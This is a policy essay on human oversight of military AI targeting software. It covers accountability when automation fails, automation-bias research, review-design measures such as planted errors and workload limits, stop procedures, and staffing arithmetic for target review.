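A rule requiring human oversight can leave the overseer with the blame but without real control. Madeleine Elish, an American anthropologist, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft.

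The tactical director an Army board blamed for the 2003 shootdown of Lieutenant White's F/A-18 resembles the people in Elish's cases. The Gettysburg's captain is a weaker example, because he could have found out about the ship's faulty equipment. Elish's objection is therefore strongest when the overseer lacked the information, time or authority to prevent the mistake, and it doesn't excuse someone who had all three and didn't use them.

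The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. An analyst who believes software that mislabels a farmer's truck as a rocket launcher doesn't intend to kill a farmer. For some attacks on civilians, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough, meaning that the person knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. An analyst who knew that one label in ten was wrong and still approved each one in seconds might meet that standard. But the analyst could answer that senior officers had accepted the error rate and set the pace.

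Prosecutors might then turn to the commander. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. But if the analyst made an honest mistake and so committed no crime, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented or punished. Everyone involved could escape conviction even though the strike killed people who should have been safe.

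Commanders remain answerable for their own decisions. The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Commanders decide how many analysts review a list, how long the analysts get, what evidence they see and whether they can refuse. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, told the UN experts that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That is broadly right for the analyst, but a commander who removed the analyst's control should become more accountable.

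This reply to Elish is persuasive only if armed forces record those decisions. An inquiry that has a record of the analyst's clicks, but not of the order to process 400 names by noon, will tend to blame the analyst. States can also accept responsibility without convicting anyone. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

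People also work differently depending on what they expect to answer for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors with an imperfect computer aid than students who were accountable for other things or for nothing. An army that holds its analysts accountable only for the number of targets they process is unlikely to get the same benefit.

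### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Armed forces can make human approval more useful by having people record their own judgement before they see the software's label. In the farm case, the analyst would look at the picture and write "truck, pipes?" before the label appeared, then compare the two.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to reduce overreliance on AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using a task about replacing ingredients in meals. People followed wrong AI advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they received it with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A military that chose software by user preference might therefore buy a version that does less to prevent overreliance.

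Having people decide before they see the software's answer does not guarantee that they will avoid overreliance. Holbrook's drone operators usually reversed their first answer when the robot disagreed, but they had only their memory to check it against. The method probably helps most when the evidence stays on the screen. It takes time, because people have to judge every case before they can use the software's work. It is also of little use when software draws a list of names from millions of phone records, because the analyst has nothing to judge until the list exists. Commanders could still use it on a random sample to measure how often people and software disagree.

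### Uncertainty, dates and explanations

Confidence figures can help people judge when to look harder. In a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, 30 pilots used an aid that diagnosed ice on a simulated aircraft. Those who saw continually updated confidence figures had fewer stalls, and were more likely to reverse a wrong first response, than those who knew only the aid's overall reliability. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that confidence figures helped people match their trust to the software's accuracy, but didn't improve the decisions that people and software made together. Showing these figures takes almost no effort, but they can mislead if the software assigns high confidence to wrong answers, as Nguyen's image networks did.

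The age of the data is simpler to show and harder to get wrong. At Minab, the useful date was the date of the newest evidence about the building, not of the latest approval. A record that officials renewed last month from an old photograph should appear old. Software could hold back any target whose newest picture is more than, say, 90 days old until somebody obtains another. That would take satellite time and analysts' hours, and would delay attacks on many lawful targets that hadn't changed.

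Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. An explanation such as "long tubes on a military-style chassis" sounds convincing, but it could also describe a farmer's truck.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations could reduce overreliance when they made an answer much easier to check, for example in a difficult maze. To help an operator tell a farm truck from a launcher, the software could enlarge the ends of the tubes, where the sprinkler heads are, or show the closest matching photograph of each vehicle side by side. Designers should therefore test explanations on wrong recommendations as well as right ones, and count how many people each explanation misleads.

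### Planted errors and training

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in pictures that resembled airport X-rays. They missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Airports use software that inserts images of fake weapons into real X-rays, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

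A targeting cell could do the same by adding known errors to its list. Suppose supervisors plant six errors among 300 nominations a day, and over ten days the analysts catch 48 of the 60. The estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. This estimate would be a better basis for trusting human review than anything armed forces have published about Gaza or Iran.

Somebody might attack a planted target, so a separate system has to remove every one before approval, and that system needs testing too. Planted errors also take up analysts' time and may be easier to spot than real ones. If they are all mistyped coordinates, analysts will get better at spotting those but still miss schools on the target list. Supervisors could plant confirmed past mistakes instead, if somebody has investigated enough strikes to find them.

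Training can also expose operators to failures of the software. In a 2008 study, Elin Bahner and colleagues gave 24 volunteers a decision aid for running a simulated plant. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though the training didn't eliminate overreliance. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that training people specifically about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Such training is cheap enough to be worth doing, but it wouldn't by itself make an analyst notice a vehicle that the software never labelled.

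Training on the task itself may matter more, as it may have for the West Point cadets. Soldiers also need to keep working some cases by hand. Time spent practicing reduces the number of targets a unit can process, but the Patriot force shows the risk of treating training as the easiest thing to cut.

### Limits on targets per reviewer

The United States already limits how much work some human reviewers may do in a day, though not in targeting. After reports in the 1980s that overworked laboratories were missing signs of cervical cancer, Congress passed a law under which a technician may examine no more than 100 slides by eye in 24 hours. This is a maximum for the fastest workers, not a quota. Spread over eight hours, it allows just under five minutes a slide.

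A similar limit in a targeting cell would protect the reviewer from a commander who wants more names. It would also make overload visible, because cases would queue instead of being approved in a hurry. There is little evidence for a particular number. The 70 per cent threshold for overload comes from operators who were redirecting weapons, not checking names. A limit also has to allow for difficult cases, or analysts will rush doubtful identifications to stay on schedule.

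Because of the limit, some lawful targets will be struck late or will escape. A commander might need to override it to strike a missile launcher that is about to fire. Each override should be recorded with a name and a reason, otherwise the emergency procedure may become routine.

### Limits on area and time

The directive's limits on an attack's area and time reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. Imagine a drone that makes, on average, one wrong attack for every 200 square kilometres it watches for an hour:

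100 square kilometres × 8 hours ÷ 200 = 4 wrong attacks

10 square kilometres × 1 hour ÷ 200 = 0.05 wrong attacks

The second drone would attack by mistake in about one mission in twenty. These figures assume that mistakes are spread evenly, which they won't be if a road full of buses runs through the smaller area, so a commander still has to know what is there. A shorter mission also helps with this, since a valley that was empty at noon is more likely to still be empty at one o'clock than at eight.

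The limits directly reduce a weapon's military usefulness, because a mobile launcher can drive out of the permitted area and an enemy who discovers the boundary can wait outside it. They also do little to protect a fixed building that planners have wrongly listed as a target, since the school would have been in the middle of any area they drew.

### Stop procedures

A stop button is useful only if people know when to press it and the order reaches every weapon. Knight Capital's staff made their problem worse by trying to fix it, and on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown the order to cease fire took almost five minutes. Crews should practise the whole sequence with one link jammed and the senior officer busy. They should measure the time from the first report of a mistake to the last weapon's confirmation, and count the weapons that never confirm.

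A weapon that continues its attack after losing contact needs tighter limits on area and time, because no stop order can reach it.

Stopping decision-support software means taking a faulty model or data source out of use during a campaign. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes that Congress make this automatic. After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would suspend the system in comparable missions, order an independent review and explain publicly what the system did. The strongest argument for the proposal is that a faulty system can repeat its error across every target it handles. But if staff can no longer do the work without the software, suspending it during a war might make their decisions worse. A credible stop rule therefore requires an army to keep people who can work without the system. An enemy might also fake evidence of civilian deaths to trigger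 a suspension, so somebody would have to assess the evidence quickly.

### Central Command after Minab

Since the school strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag contradictions and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more publicly available information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

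These changes address the known failures at Minab fairly directly, but Maven still can't correct the official intelligence databases. If an analyst removes a school from one strike list but nobody updates the database, the school may reappear on the next list. No one has published how many wrong targets the new checks have caught or how many false warnings they produce.

A second machine check is independent only to the extent that it can catch the first one's errors. If Maven's re-review uses the same outdated database as the original recommendation, it will repeat the database's errors. A check that compares the database with a new satellite image is much more likely to catch them, though it may share other weaknesses with the first check. For example, two image models trained on similar photographs could both mistake a walled playground for a parade ground.

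Before buying a second system to check the first, a force could test it on the first system's known errors and count how many it catches. That count matters more than overall accuracy, because a model that is right about 99 per cent of buildings might still be wrong about the same 1 per cent as the first.

The new flags could also change how people behave. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old records even before it could. Now that it can, they have a better reason to treat a missing flag as reassurance. The invented figures below assume a list with 20 wrong targets. Reviewers correct every error the software flags. They catch half of the unflagged errors if they stay alert, but only a tenth if they relax.

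| Errors the software flags | Wrong targets left, alert reviewers | Wrong targets left, relaxed reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No software check | 10 | Not applicable |
| 70 per cent | 3 | 5 |
| 30 per cent | 7 | 13 |

With these figures, the software has to catch at least 44 per cent of the errors to make up for reviewers becoming less careful. A check that catches too few can leave more wrong targets than no check at all, 13 instead of 10. To test whether Maven's analysts have become less careful, Central Command could plant errors that the software is known to miss and see whether the analysts still catch them.

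A second person may not help much either. In the training experiment from 2000, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss a problem the computer hadn't reported, or to follow its wrong advice. The second analyst should therefore have other evidence and work without seeing the first analyst's answer.

### Staffing a day's review

Suppose a headquarters receives 300 nominations a day and wants two independent reviewers to spend 12 minutes on each:

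300 × 12 minutes × 2 reviewers = 7,200 minutes = 120 reviewer-hours

If analysts work ten-hour shifts, the 70 per cent limit allows each of them seven hours of review, so the headquarters needs 18 analysts. Suppose that 15 of the 300 nominations are wrong, and that a 12-minute review has a 70 per cent chance of catching an error and a four-minute review a 40 per cent chance. These catch rates are invented, and a force would have to measure its own, for instance by planting errors.

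| Review of each nomination | Reviewer-hours | Analysts | Wrong targets approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two independent reviewers, 12 minutes each | 120 | 18 | 1.4 |
| One reviewer, 12 minutes | 60 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Two independent reviewers, 4 minutes each | 40 | 6 | 5.4 |
| One reviewer, 4 minutes | 20 | 3 | 9 |
| Two reviewers, 12 minutes each, but the second sees the first's approval and catches only 10 per cent of what is left | 120 | 18 | 4.1 |

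Dropping one reviewer saves 60 hours and lets about three more wrong targets through each day. It also removes someone who might have known the valley or checked a different map. Cutting both reviews to four minutes saves 80 hours and lets about four more through. A second analyst still reviews each target, but neither analyst has time to phone anyone or find a newer image. The option in the last row is the least efficient, because it uses 18 analysts and gives little more protection than nine would.

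Careful reviewers also reject some lawful targets. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the 285 correct nominations, a single reviewer holds up about nine a day, and two reviewers, either of whom can stop a strike, hold up about 17. Someone has to look at these again, which adds to the 120 hours, and a launcher among them might fire in the meantime.

A commander with only nine analysts could keep both the full review time and the second reviewer by reviewing fewer nominations. The same 60 hours would allow two independent 12-minute reviews for each of 150 nominations, while the other 150 waited. On average, fewer than one wrong target a day would get through review.
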